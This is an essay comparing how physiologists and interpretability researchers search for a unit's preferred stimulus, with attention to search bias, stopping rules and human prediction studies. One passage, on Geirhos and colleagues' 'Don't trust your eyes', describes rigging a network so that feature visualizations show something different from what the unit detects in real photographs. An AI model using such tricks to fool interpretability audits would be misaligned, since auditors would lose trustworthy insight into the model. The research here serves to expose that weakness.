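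Even a correct local test can mislead if it covers only some of the dimensions. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, distinguish three shapes the response can take around a stimulus. At a peak, every small change lowers the response. On a ridge, some changes lower it and others make no difference. At a saddle, the stimulus is the best along one dimension and the worst along another. For example, a cell might prefer medium-sized shapes and respond more the further their colour is from grey, towards either red or green. An experimenter who varies only the size of grey shapes will find a maximum at medium size, even though making the shape red or green would increase the response.

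DiMattina and Zhang also describe conditions under which a neuron has no peak. One example is a cell whose response is *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of two points, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are non-zero connection strengths, and *g* always rises with its input. Brightening a point with a positive weight always raises the response, and so does darkening one with a negative weight, so the response keeps rising until the monitor reaches the limits of its range. DiMattina and Zhang extend this result to networks of several layers, provided that no layer leading to the cell is larger than the one before it, each unit's output rises with its input, and the connections are not degenerate (which would let some changes in the input cancel out). In such a network, the best image always lies at the limit of what the experimenter allows. Many sensory neurons fire more as contrast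 increases, so a response may stop rising only because the screen has reached its maximum contrast. For this reason, experimenters often fix the contrast before they search.

No experiment can prove that no image would beat the best one found. An experimenter can at most put a limit on how common better images are. If 3,000 random images from some source all fail to beat the current best, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 images from that source is better, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is just under 0.05. That limit can allow for a great many better images, since even among black-and-white grids of 10 by 10 squares, one in 1,000 is about 10^27 images.

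The predictive claim is easier to test in a recording session, because the experimenter can show new images and compare the responses with the predictions. Success in a test like Yamane and colleagues' comparison of two lineages is good evidence about which features matter to the cell, but it is not good evidence that either lineage contains the cell's preferred stimulus.

### The luckiest of 500 images

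All of these claims rely on measured responses, and the highest of many measurements is nearly always higher than the true average response to that image. Suppose that 500 images all evoke exactly 10 spikes on average, so there is no best image to find. Suppose also that the spike count varies between presentations according to a Poisson distribution, a common model of neural noise in which the variance equals the mean. A single response then has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 spikes, and the average of five responses has a standard error of about 1.4 spikes.

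The largest of 500 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. The image that looks best will therefore score about

10 + 3.04 × 1.41 ≈ 14.3 spikes.

An exact calculation gives about 14.6, because the Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. The image that looks worst will score about 6. One image now seems to evoke more than twice as many spikes as another, and the difference will be highly significant in a statistical test that doesn't account for how the two were picked.

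Real differences between the images reduce this error but don't remove it. If the true averages vary around 10 spikes with a standard deviation of 1.4, the same as the noise, the top-scoring image will score about 16. Its true average will be only about 13, so half of its apparent advantage is luck. The image with the highest true average, around 14.3, will usually be further down the list.

The remedy is to retest the top images and ignore their old scores. Showing each of the top ten 20 more times adds 200 presentations, only 8% of the 2,500 in the original search. If the images are all equally effective, the new averages will scatter around 10, and the apparent best image will lose its lead. But reporting the highest of the ten new averages repeats the mistake on a smaller scale. The new standard error is 0.7, and the best of ten draws lies about 1.5 standard errors above the mean, so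 the highest average will be about 11.1. To get an unbiased figure, the experimenter has to choose the image with one set of trials and measure its response with another.

Comparing whole generations avoids most of the problem, since the average of 30 pictures doesn't depend on which one was lucky. The result still depends on what the experimenter compares the last generation with. In *Visual prototypes*, the final pictures beat the first generation in 71% of the IT searches in one monkey and 83% in the other. They beat reference images, chosen because they drove the site well, in only 61% and 55%. An experimenter can therefore call a search successful because the response clearly rose, even if it ended no higher than the response to a photograph that was available at the start.

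### When the cell changes during the search

Real neurons adapt, so their expected response to an image can change during a search, although the discussion so far has assumed that it stays the same. An evolutionary search causes adaptation because its images become more and more alike. DiMattina and Zhang point out that this happens towards the end of a run, when the experimenter is watching for the response to level off, and they cite the experiments by Yamane and colleagues as an example.

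Suppose each new generation of pictures would raise a rested cell's response by 1 spike a second, but adaptation to so many similar pictures lowers it by 1. The response curve will be flat, and the experimenter will conclude that the search has finished even though the pictures are still improving. If adaptation is slightly stronger, the curve will fall, as though the search had passed the peak.

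*Visual prototypes* measured part of this effect by showing the same reference images throughout each search. The median response to them fell by 2 to 3 spikes a second in one monkey and by 5 to 7 in the other, depending on the area. The median gains for the evolving pictures were much larger, at 16 to 55 spikes a second, so adaptation can't have hidden most of the progress. But the reference images probably underestimate the adaptation, because a cell adapts most to what has just been shown, and the reference images do not come to resemble one another as the evolving pictures do.

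Mixing in random images lets the cell recover somewhat, but it uses presentations that could have gone to the search. Near the end, the experimenter can also repeat a picture from an early generation. If it evokes a much weaker response than it did the first time, a flat curve may conceal real improvement. Another option is to stop for a while and then compare early and late pictures in random order, as Ponce and colleagues did two days after one of their searches.

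Changes in the recording can be just as misleading. If the electrode moves away from the cell, the equipment misses some spikes and the response seems to level off or fall. If it moves closer, the response seems to rise even though the pictures are no better. Benda and colleagues warn that an automated search may follow these changes instead of the neuron's actual responses. Reference images help because a change in the recording also affects the measured responses to them.

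Adaptation also raises a problem that no control removes, because a cell's preferred stimulus, like its response, may depend on what it has seen before. DiMattina and Zhang conclude that the optimum may be well defined only for a given history of stimuli and responses. If a search ends with a curved edge after 2,000 curved pictures, that edge is the best picture for a cell with that history, but the same cell might prefer something else after the animal has looked at trees for an hour.

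### Searches that end in different places

If the response surface has a ridge, many stimuli are equally good, and two searches need not end with the same one. Xiao and Kreiman examined this by repeating searches on network units, starting from ten different sets of random pictures. The final activations had a standard deviation of less than 10%, but the final pictures were different.

They then made a series of pictures between two end points by blending the lists of numbers that encode them. In the deeper layers, the middle picture drove the unit less well than either end point, though still better than most photographs. The end points may therefore be separate peaks of similar height, or they may lie on a single curved ridge that the straight line between them leaves. The tests could not distinguish these possibilities. So when lineages agree, it matters whether they match in the strength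 of the response, in the picture, or in some feature that different pictures share.

Judging by whether the picture has settled is also risky. Wang and Ponce found that the paths of 264 searches in monkeys closely resembled random walks, in which each step goes in a random direction. Even searches driven by pure noise had paths of this shape. Many of the generator's 4,096 numbers hardly affect the picture, so the neuron's responses don't guide them and they drift. The real searches moved further than noise would explain along the directions that change the picture most, so the neurons were guiding them, but some of what appears in a final picture is there by chance.

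The pictures become more alike as a search goes on. In tests on network units, the average angle between two codes (the lists of numbers from which the generator makes pictures) in the same generation shrank from 90 degrees to about 29, largely because the codes, treated as vectors, grow longer. A step of a given size changes the direction of a long code less than that of a short one, and for this generator the direction determines most of the pattern while the length mainly affects the contrast. The codes would also grow longer in a random walk, so a row of nearly identical pictures at the end of a search is weak evidence that the neuron's response has reached its maximum.

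### A different optimizer can climb higher

A simple way to test whether a search stopped too early is to try another method on the same cell. Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm, the type of evolutionary search Ponce and colleagues had used, with two methods that estimate how to change a picture to increase the response. Finite-difference gradient descent makes small changes to the picture and compares the responses. Natural evolution strategies makes its estimate from the responses to pictures scattered randomly around the current one.

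In Xiao and Kreiman's tests without noise, both alternatives did better than the genetic algorithm on units in the later layers and worse on units in the early ones. When they added Poisson noise, with a good image evoking about 20 spikes, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as the alternatives in every layer, and finite differences often failed to find good images at all. This is because the noise in a 20-spike response has a standard deviation of about 4.5 spikes, which almost completely hides the effect of a small change that adds half a spike.

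Because different settings and algorithms made little difference overall, Xiao and Kreiman suggested that the method's performance was "locally near-optimal". But a much better method could still exist outside the range they tested, just as a better image could exist far from a locally optimal one. Two years later, Wang and Ponce tried a wider range of methods, starting with 12 optimizers on network units, and found one that did much better.

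CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) performed best. It draws a cloud of new codes around a central code. Once the responses are measured, it moves the centre towards a weighted average of the highest-ranked codes and adjusts the size of the next step. It is also designed to learn the best shape for the cloud, but with 4,096 dimensions it learned so slowly that the cloud stayed almost perfectly round. Wang and Ponce attribute its success to searching locally in directions that change the picture and taking smaller effective steps as the search goes on.

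They gave each method 3,000 presentations and compared the true activation of its best picture with the highest activation any method had reached for the same unit. In the noisiest condition, the standard deviation of a response was half the size of the response.

| Layer of AlexNet | Noise | Genetic algorithm | CMA-ES (a faster version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | None | 53% | 84% |
| Second | High | 41% | 57% |
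| Eighth | None | 31% | 70% |
| Eighth | High | 23% | 33% |

Across all layers, standard CMA-ES reached nearly twice the genetic algorithm's activation without noise and about 46% more with high noise. In the bottom row, which matters most for anyone recording from IT, even the better method reached only a third of an activation that the unit was known to be capable of. An experimenter recording from a real neuron would not have known that the search had fallen short.

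Wang and Ponce then ran the two methods on the same recording sites in two monkeys. They excluded two of the 14 experiments because neither method raised the firing rate. In the other 12, the final response with CMA-ES was on average 44% higher than with the genetic algorithm, so the genetic algorithm had typically stopped well below the rates these neurons could reach. Further runs of the genetic algorithm from new random starts might well have agreed with one another at that lower level. Agreement between runs of one method is therefore much weaker evidence of a maximum than agreement between methods.

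It may be possible to improve on CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce designed a variant that keeps all codes at the same length, and without noise it reached 87% for units in the eighth layer. With high noise it fell to 32%, no better than the version in the table. Wang and Ponce still used CMA-ES for their 2026 experiments, and *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which studies the image changes that visual units tolerate, runs it with 50 candidates per iteration.

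### Looking for the peak or measuring the slope

Benda and colleagues doubt whether researchers should search for the stimulus that evokes the strongest response. In hearing research, automated searches had found sounds that evoke high firing rates, but the results had little impact, perhaps because a strong response doesn't necessarily reveal what a neuron contributes to processing. The alternative is to choose stimuli that help estimate the tuning function, which are often not the ones that make the cell fire most.

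A cell with a Gaussian tuning function of known height and width shows why. The experimenter wants to know where the peak is. If *f*(*x*) is the expected response to stimulus *x* and *f*′(*x*) is the slope of the function there, the information from one presentation with Poisson noise is

*I*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*)² / *f*(*x*).

This quantity, the Fisher information, is larger when a small shift of the peak would change the response noticeably. At the peak itself the slope is zero, so repeating the best stimulus reveals almost nothing about whether the true peak lies slightly to one side. The information is greatest at √2 widths from the peak, where the cell fires at 37% of its maximum. Benda and colleagues describe a related result from an auditory receptor neuron, for which the most informative set of sounds was centred on the steepest part of the tuning curve. An automated search needed about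 20 rounds to find that set.

Estimating a model's parameters also gives the experimenter a better reason to stop. After each response, a computer can calculate how uncertain the parameters still are and choose the stimulus expected to reduce that uncertainty most. The experimenter can decide beforehand how much uncertainty is acceptable and stop when the uncertainty falls to that level. A search for the maximum has no such stopping rule, because nobody can calculate how far away an undiscovered peak is.

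However, the calculation is valid only if the model is right, and some stimuli cannot be used to detect that it is wrong. DiMattina and Zhang give the example of a signal that passes through an input connection of strength *w*, an intermediate unit, and an output connection of strength *v*. If the test stimuli are all weak, the intermediate unit's output may be nearly proportional to some power *α* of its input. The response then depends only on *v* · *w*^*α*, so countless pairs of values fit equally well. With *α* = 2, for example, doubling *w* and dividing *v* by four leaves the response unchanged. Repeating the same stimuli doesn't help, so the experimenter has to use stronger ones that drive the intermediate unit over its full range.

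To decide between two models, the most useful stimulus is the one for which their predictions differ most. If the noise is the same at every firing rate, this means choosing *x* to maximize [*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)]², where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the models' predictions. DiMattina and Zhang describe a simulation of a problem much like that of the pear cell, in which the question is whether a neuron adds or multiplies the signals from two parts of an image. The simulated neuron added them. After a first round of stimuli chosen to estimate both models, a standard statistical criterion identified the right one about half the time. Another 500 stimuli chosen to separate the models raised this to 24 of 25 cases, while 500 random stimuli brought no improvement.

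## Did interpretability learn the lessons about search bias?

Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how artificial neural networks work, also search for preferred stimuli, but they avoid nearly all the practical limits of a recording session. The same image always produces the same activation in a unit. The unit doesn't adapt, and researchers can still test it years later with a million new images. They can also compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, using a procedure called backpropagation that takes one backward pass through the network.

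Noise and lack of time therefore can't explain a misleading result from a search on a unit. The starting images, the allowed changes, the generator, the selection of units and the wording of the result can still mislead, as they did in physiology. Interpretability researchers ran into all of these problems between 2009 and 2023 and found partial remedies, mostly without drawing on the physiologists' work, judging by their reference lists. Some groups may have known the earlier work without citing it, but their papers didn't direct readers to it.

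### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for the image that most activates a unit among all images of a fixed overall strength:

*x*\* = arg max *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*

Here *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation, ‖*x*‖ is the image's strength (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and *ρ* is the average strength of the training images. The computer starts from random pixels, then repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and rescales the image to strength *ρ* until the activation hardly rises. Erhan and colleagues called the procedure activation maximization, and the 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* credits them with introducing it.

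Fixing the image's strength, ‖*x*‖, avoids the problem that DiMattina and Zhang later described in neurons, where the response keeps rising with contrast. A first-layer unit responds to a weighted sum of the pixels, *w* · *x*. With ‖*x*‖ fixed at *ρ*, the best image is *ρw*/‖*w*‖, a picture of the unit's weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so the computer has to search for their best images.

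Erhan and colleagues tried this on two types of three-layer network, trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random images, and most runs ended at roughly the same picture, with similar activations. This surprised them because a third-layer unit could easily have many separate peaks. On larger patches, of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer agreed.

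The paper compares its approach to neuroscientists' analysis of individual neurons. It cites two models of visual cortex, but no recordings from searches for a neuron's preferred stimulus. It describes activation maximization as new to the best of its authors' knowledge, but Harth and Tzanakou had used gradient ascent, with an estimated gradient, in the visual system 35 years earlier.

Ideas from neuroscience had at least one route into interpretability. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a Stanford web page about a network from 2010, shows a unit's best image together with the changes that the unit tolerates. Besides Erhan and colleagues, it cites a 2006 paper by Berkes and Wiskott on the mathematical analysis of receptive fields. Showing the tolerated changes is an improvement because a single best image can't reveal whether it lies on a sharp peak or a ridge in the unit's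 response.

### When the best image is static

In larger networks trained on photographs, activation maximization has a different problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain that simply following the gradient produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

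The static is a correct answer to the original question, because it activates the unit more than a photograph does. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the unit does with photographs. Physiologists who evolved solid shapes never had to choose between these two aims, because their generator couldn't draw static.

The usual solution is a regularizer, an extra term or step that steers the search towards more natural images. Olah and colleagues describe three families:

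- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels. They remove noise, but they also discourage genuine edges.
- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- Learned priors confine or attract the search to images resembling those that another model has learned from. They give the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the prior.

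The regularizer can determine which image the search selects, as an invented example shows. Suppose a noisy image gives an activation of 50 and has a roughness of 40, while a smooth image gives 30 and has a roughness of 5. The computer maximizes the activation minus *λ* times the roughness. With *λ* = 0.5, the noisy image wins by 30 to 27.5. With *λ* = 0.6, the smooth one wins by 27 to 26. Nothing about the unit determines which *λ* is right. Researchers generally pick the setting whose images look best to them, so human taste influences the search much as it did when Tanaka's group judged which picture was simpler.

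Olah and colleagues acknowledged that weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but produces images with little connection to real use, while strong regularization does the reverse. None of the 19 works they cite is a physiological study, so they seem to have learned about generator bias from their own failures.

Because one search gives only one picture, they also ran several searches at once and added a diversity term that penalizes similarity between the results. To measure similarity, the computer takes two channels (sets of units that detect the same feature at different places), multiplies their activations at every position, and adds up the products. The sums for all pairs of channels form a table for each picture, and the diversity term compares these tables. Since each sum covers all positions, moving a pattern sideways hardly changes the table, so two pictures have to contain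 different patterns to count as different.

For one channel, the ordinary search produced a picture of two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse pictures included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars. A physiologist who stopped at the first picture would have reported a dog-head cell for the first channel and probably a cat cell for the second.

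The diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, because it pushes the pictures to differ from one another. It also varies them only within the range that the regularizers allow, so ten diverse pictures can share the same bias.

Researchers still use these methods, now often on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few active features from a long learned list. *SALVE* (2025) treats each feature as a unit and visualizes it by starting from noise and maximizing the feature's activation, with penalties on large pixel values and roughness, and random transformations at each step. The units are new, but the candidate images are chosen as they were in 2017. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that such hand-designed regularizers may introduce external biases. It also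 criticizes methods that guide an image generator with a written prompt, because information is lost when an image is turned into words. It proposes a method without a prompt, which removes that source of distortion, but any replacement still needs a definition of a natural image, and that definition comes from a collection of photographs that somebody chose.

### Does the picture show the unit or the generator?

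The learned generator that physiologists later used to evolve images came from interpretability. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over the codes *y* from which a generator network *G* draws its images. The computer maximizes

*h*(*G*(*y*)) − *λ*‖*y*‖

and also keeps each number in the code within a range typical of photographs. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, so the search changes only the code. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was, which confirms that choosing by appearance is not the same as choosing by activation.

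Physiology did have an influence here. Nguyen and colleagues say neuroscience inspired them and cite the 2005 report of a cell in a human patient that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her printed name. Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote that report, later helped apply the learned generator to neurons. But Nguyen and colleagues cite none of the work on V4 or IT, where physiologists had struggled for decades to choose stimuli. They give their own reasons for not relying on photographs. A collection may lack the most informative images, and a unit that responds to a lawn mower on grass may be responding to the grass. Desimone and colleagues had cut up photographs because of the second problem.

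They then tested whether the pictures reflect the unit or the prior. They trained three networks on 2,000 categories each, half containing ordinary photographs and half containing altered ones. To alter the photographs, they cut each one into quarters and shuffled them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The pictures for the altered categories' units showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and blur, even though the generator had learned only from ordinary photographs. If the generator were responsible for the sharp, coherent objects in other pictures, it should have produced them for these units too.

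This test gives better evidence than physiologists can get, because they can't decide what a neuron learns and then check whether the search recovers it. But it covers only three kinds of alteration, and the generator could draw all of them. The same generator drew human and animal faces badly, and its images got worse as the network under study became less like the one the generator had learned to invert. A poor picture may therefore come from a mismatch between the two networks. Wang and Ponce's searches in V1 with a generator that draws whole objects failed for a similar reason.

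From 2019, neuroscientists borrowed in turn from network research, when Ponce, Bashivan and their colleagues used these methods on monkeys. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the technique to network models of the human visual cortex fitted to brain scans. It describes activation maximization as originally designed for studying features inside networks, which is true of the name and the modern procedure but leaves out the older attempts to maximize a visual cell's response.

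### One unit, several meanings

Instead of synthesizing preferred stimuli, many researchers sort a large collection of real examples by activation and read the top ten, as a physiologist might with a tray of objects. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much the results depend on the collection. The version of BERT they used, a language model Google published in 2018, represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one unit in the final layer.

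The study used 624,712 sentences from four sources. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences described people taking things, such as a document or a walkie-talkie, out of a bag or pocket. A researcher who saw only one of these lists would have had good grounds to label the unit with confidence.

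To see how common this was, two annotators read each group of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether the ten were top examples or chosen at random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

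A random direction is a random weighted mixture of all 768 units. The top sentences for these mixtures had patterns as often as the top sentences for single units, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a unit stands for one concept. Across the four sources, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. This average is imprecise because it comes from only five to eight of the unit groups from each source. But the comparison with random sentences is clear enough to rule out that the annotators imagined all the patterns.

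Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for the illusion. Each source of text occupies its own region of BERT's 768-dimensional space, and BERT places sentences on similar subjects close together. If a unit measured how far east a sentence lies on a map, the easternmost Quora questions might fall in a cluster about songs and the easternmost Wikipedia sentences in a cluster about battles. Readers notice the subject of the cluster and mistake it for what the unit measures.

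Pooling the sources would not have solved this. In 62% of comparisons between two sources, all ten top sentences from one activated the unit more than any from the other, so a pooled top ten would have come from one source and hidden the other's pattern. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest also filled 48% of the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues excluded them.

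They cite no physiology, so they appear to have rediscovered starting-set bias independently. Their remedy, repeating the analysis on several datasets, has the same logic as Wang and Ponce's use of two generators on one recording site. It is also much easier in a network, because getting the activations to a new dataset takes only computing time.

### Below the top ten

Even within one dataset, the top examples are an unrepresentative sample. The top ten of the 164,246 Quora questions are 0.006% of the set. Olah and colleagues had pointed out that real examples let researchers look across the whole range of activations, whereas synthesis usually gives only the extremes.

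Bolukbasi and colleagues used that range by dividing the sentences into fifths by activation and counting how often each common word occurred in each fifth. By chance, the counts would rise or fall steadily through all five groups in 1.7% of cases (2 of 120 possible orders). Within a single source, they did so for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. The trend ran in the same direction in all four sources for about 1.6% of pairs. With 768 units and 915 words, that is roughly 11,000 pairs, compared with practically none expected by chance.

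So some units do carry information that holds across datasets, though it was hard to see from the top ten sentences. It mostly involves ordinary words such as "can", "is" and "are". A trend in the use of "can" is much less exciting than a unit for song titles, but it held across datasets, unlike the song-title pattern.

Language-model researchers commonly interpret a feature by looking at the words that activate it most, but this can miss much of what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 for song titles in quotation marks, 6 for any other quoted text, and 0 for everything else, and the dataset contains 200 titles and 5,000 other quotations. The top ten examples would all be titles, but the explanation "song titles" would cover less than 4% of the sentences that activate the feature. Examples from the middle of the range would reveal the other quotations. A purely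 random sample of active sentences would be about 96% other quotations, so a reader might miss that titles activate the feature more strongly. It is best to show examples from each part of the range, including some with zero activation, along with their activations.

Yamane and colleagues generated new shapes from those that evoked weak responses as well as those that evoked strong ones, to see what made the response fall. Neither Olah and colleagues nor Bolukbasi and colleagues cite any work by Yamane's group.

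For vision networks, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a different weakness in top images. Early features in its sparse autoencoder were often active in only a few small patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole image was a poor guide to the feature. The paper shows the most active patches instead, an idea it credits to work on language models. These patches are easier to interpret than whole photographs, much as Tanaka's critical features were easier to interpret than whole objects, but they still come from the top of the feature's activation range.

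### Can people predict a unit from its best images?

If a preferred stimulus explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using the feature visualization method of Olah and colleagues. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick which was which. They could refer to nine other images from each extreme, which were either synthetic or taken from a collection of photographs.

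With synthetic images, participants were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had meant as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered nearly four seconds faster. The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images.

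Borowski and colleagues also tested whether the selection of units mattered. They cite a concern that Nikolaus Kriegeskorte raised in a 2015 review of networks as models of biological vision, that the attractive pictures in publications might not be typical. This is one lesson about bias that interpretability researchers clearly took from vision science, since they cite it. The experiment found no significant difference between channels that researchers had picked for their clarity and channels chosen at random, but this comparison had only ten participants and could have missed a modest difference.

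Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave participants a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible, and participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Tanaka's group had similarly altered the pear by removing its head or halving its body, but they measured the effect instead of asking anyone to predict it.

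| Images shown as help | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

People scored 60% on the covered copies without any help, and choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave 63%. The synthetic images added a few percentage points, no more than photographs did. Advocates of synthesis argue that it isolates the cause of a response, while a photograph also contains things that accompany the cause. If so, synthetic images should have had their greatest advantage in this task. Two of the researchers who designed the experiment also took it and did only slightly better, so lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the result. However, the squares had a fixed size and often could not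 cover exactly the part of the image that mattered.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network, and newer, larger networks were no easier to understand than the 2014 network GoogLeNet.

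In two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also varied how extreme the test photographs were, while the images shown as help still came from the very top and bottom. When the stronger test photograph came from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as help and almost to chance with synthetic images, even though only 1% of photographs would activate the unit more. For these units, people had learned to recognize little beyond the extreme cases. They also checked whether the top images formed a separate group with its own peak, which would have made the harder task unfair, but the activations tapered off smoothly.

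The paper compares studying single units to early single-cell physiology, citing Hubel and Wiesel's work on the cat and Horace Barlow's 1972 essay on single neurons and perception. The group thus took the example of studying units one at a time from physiology, but its finding about the top images came from its own experiment.

### Feathers on the inside, a donut on the outside

These experiments leave open whether a synthetic image is merely unhelpful or can be completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it is wrong. They started with one unit that responds to feathers, *F*, and one that responds to donuts, *D*. They added a small classifier, *E*, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. In simplified form, a new unit *A* then combines the signals as follows, with *k* a very large number:

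*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first term vanishes, *A* equals *F*, and the unit responds to feathers. During activation maximization, *E* is 0, so the second term vanishes and the search moves towards an image of a donut. Applying the trick to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units with thresholds just above the level that photographs reach, so the added units stay inactive in normal use and take over once the search passes that level. The search then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

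Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few networks contain deliberate traps, so they tested an ordinary one. If a synthetic picture for the category "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the network's response to the synthetic picture was about as different from its response to cat photographs as its response to photographs of other categories was. The responses became more similar only in the last third.

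A mismatch in the early layers is weak evidence against the method, since a synthetic picture may have odd colours and textures and still contain the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but the mismatch continued into middle layers that respond to parts of objects. They ran the check only on last-layer units of one network, with one visualization method, so it doesn't show how large the problem is for other units, networks or methods.

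Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows a unit's best and worst images and its activation for each, and wants to predict its activation for a new image. If they always guess the midpoint of the two activations, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extremes and very different values in between.

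An example with two pixels shows why. Let the activation be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the two positive weights add up to 1. Whatever the weights, the best image has both pixels white, with an activation of 1, and the worst has both black, with an activation of 0. An image with only the first pixel white has an activation of *w*₁, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. We therefore can't tell which pixel matters more from the two extremes, even when we know them exactly.

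The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and real units may be far from that case. People who saw synthetic images predicted the easy cases correctly 82% of the time, and Nguyen and colleagues' pictures revealed which networks had learned from scrambled photographs. Olah and colleagues had never claimed that such pictures were enough on their own. Geirhos and colleagues call the method useful and recommend using it together with real examples from a dataset to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They add that an adversary can manipulate those examples too, so an auditor who did not train the network should not rely on either.

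## Did interpretability learn when to stop?

Researchers who study artificial units can decide when to end a search, and their stopping rules resemble the ones physiologists used. One group named Tanaka's work as an inspiration, but most of the others seem to have reached similar rules independently.

### What makes a bedroom a bedroom

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene. They simplified photographs step by step to find out which parts the network relies on. They cite as inspiration a 1993 paper in which Tanaka used a similar procedure on IT cells, along with older experiments on human recognition.

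The computer divides a photograph into segments and removes the one whose loss least lowers the network's score for the correct category. It repeats this until the network gets the category wrong. In a second version, Zhou and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects, and the computer removed one object at a time. The reduced bedroom photographs still contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. The reduced bookshop photographs still contained a bookcase in 96% of cases.

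This stopping rule is looser than Tanaka's. Tanaka's group tried to keep the response at its maximum, but here the correct category only has to stay ahead of the others. With 205 categories, it could win with a score of about 0.5% if the others shared the rest equally. The reduced picture therefore shows what is enough to tell a bedroom from the other scenes on the list. If the list gained more scenes with beds, the search would probably stop sooner, even with the same photographs. The second version removes only whole objects, so it can only give an answer in terms of whole objects. The first version didn't have this restriction and usually kept the region of the bed too, which makes the result more convincing.

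### A question reduced to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, reduced sentences instead of pictures. One of their networks reads a paragraph and a question, and marks the answer in the paragraph. They define the importance of a word *x*ᵢ as the confidence the network loses without it:

*g*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without *x*ᵢ)

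Here *x* is the question, *y* is the network's original answer, and *f* is its confidence in that answer. The computer removes the least important word, recalculates, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same.

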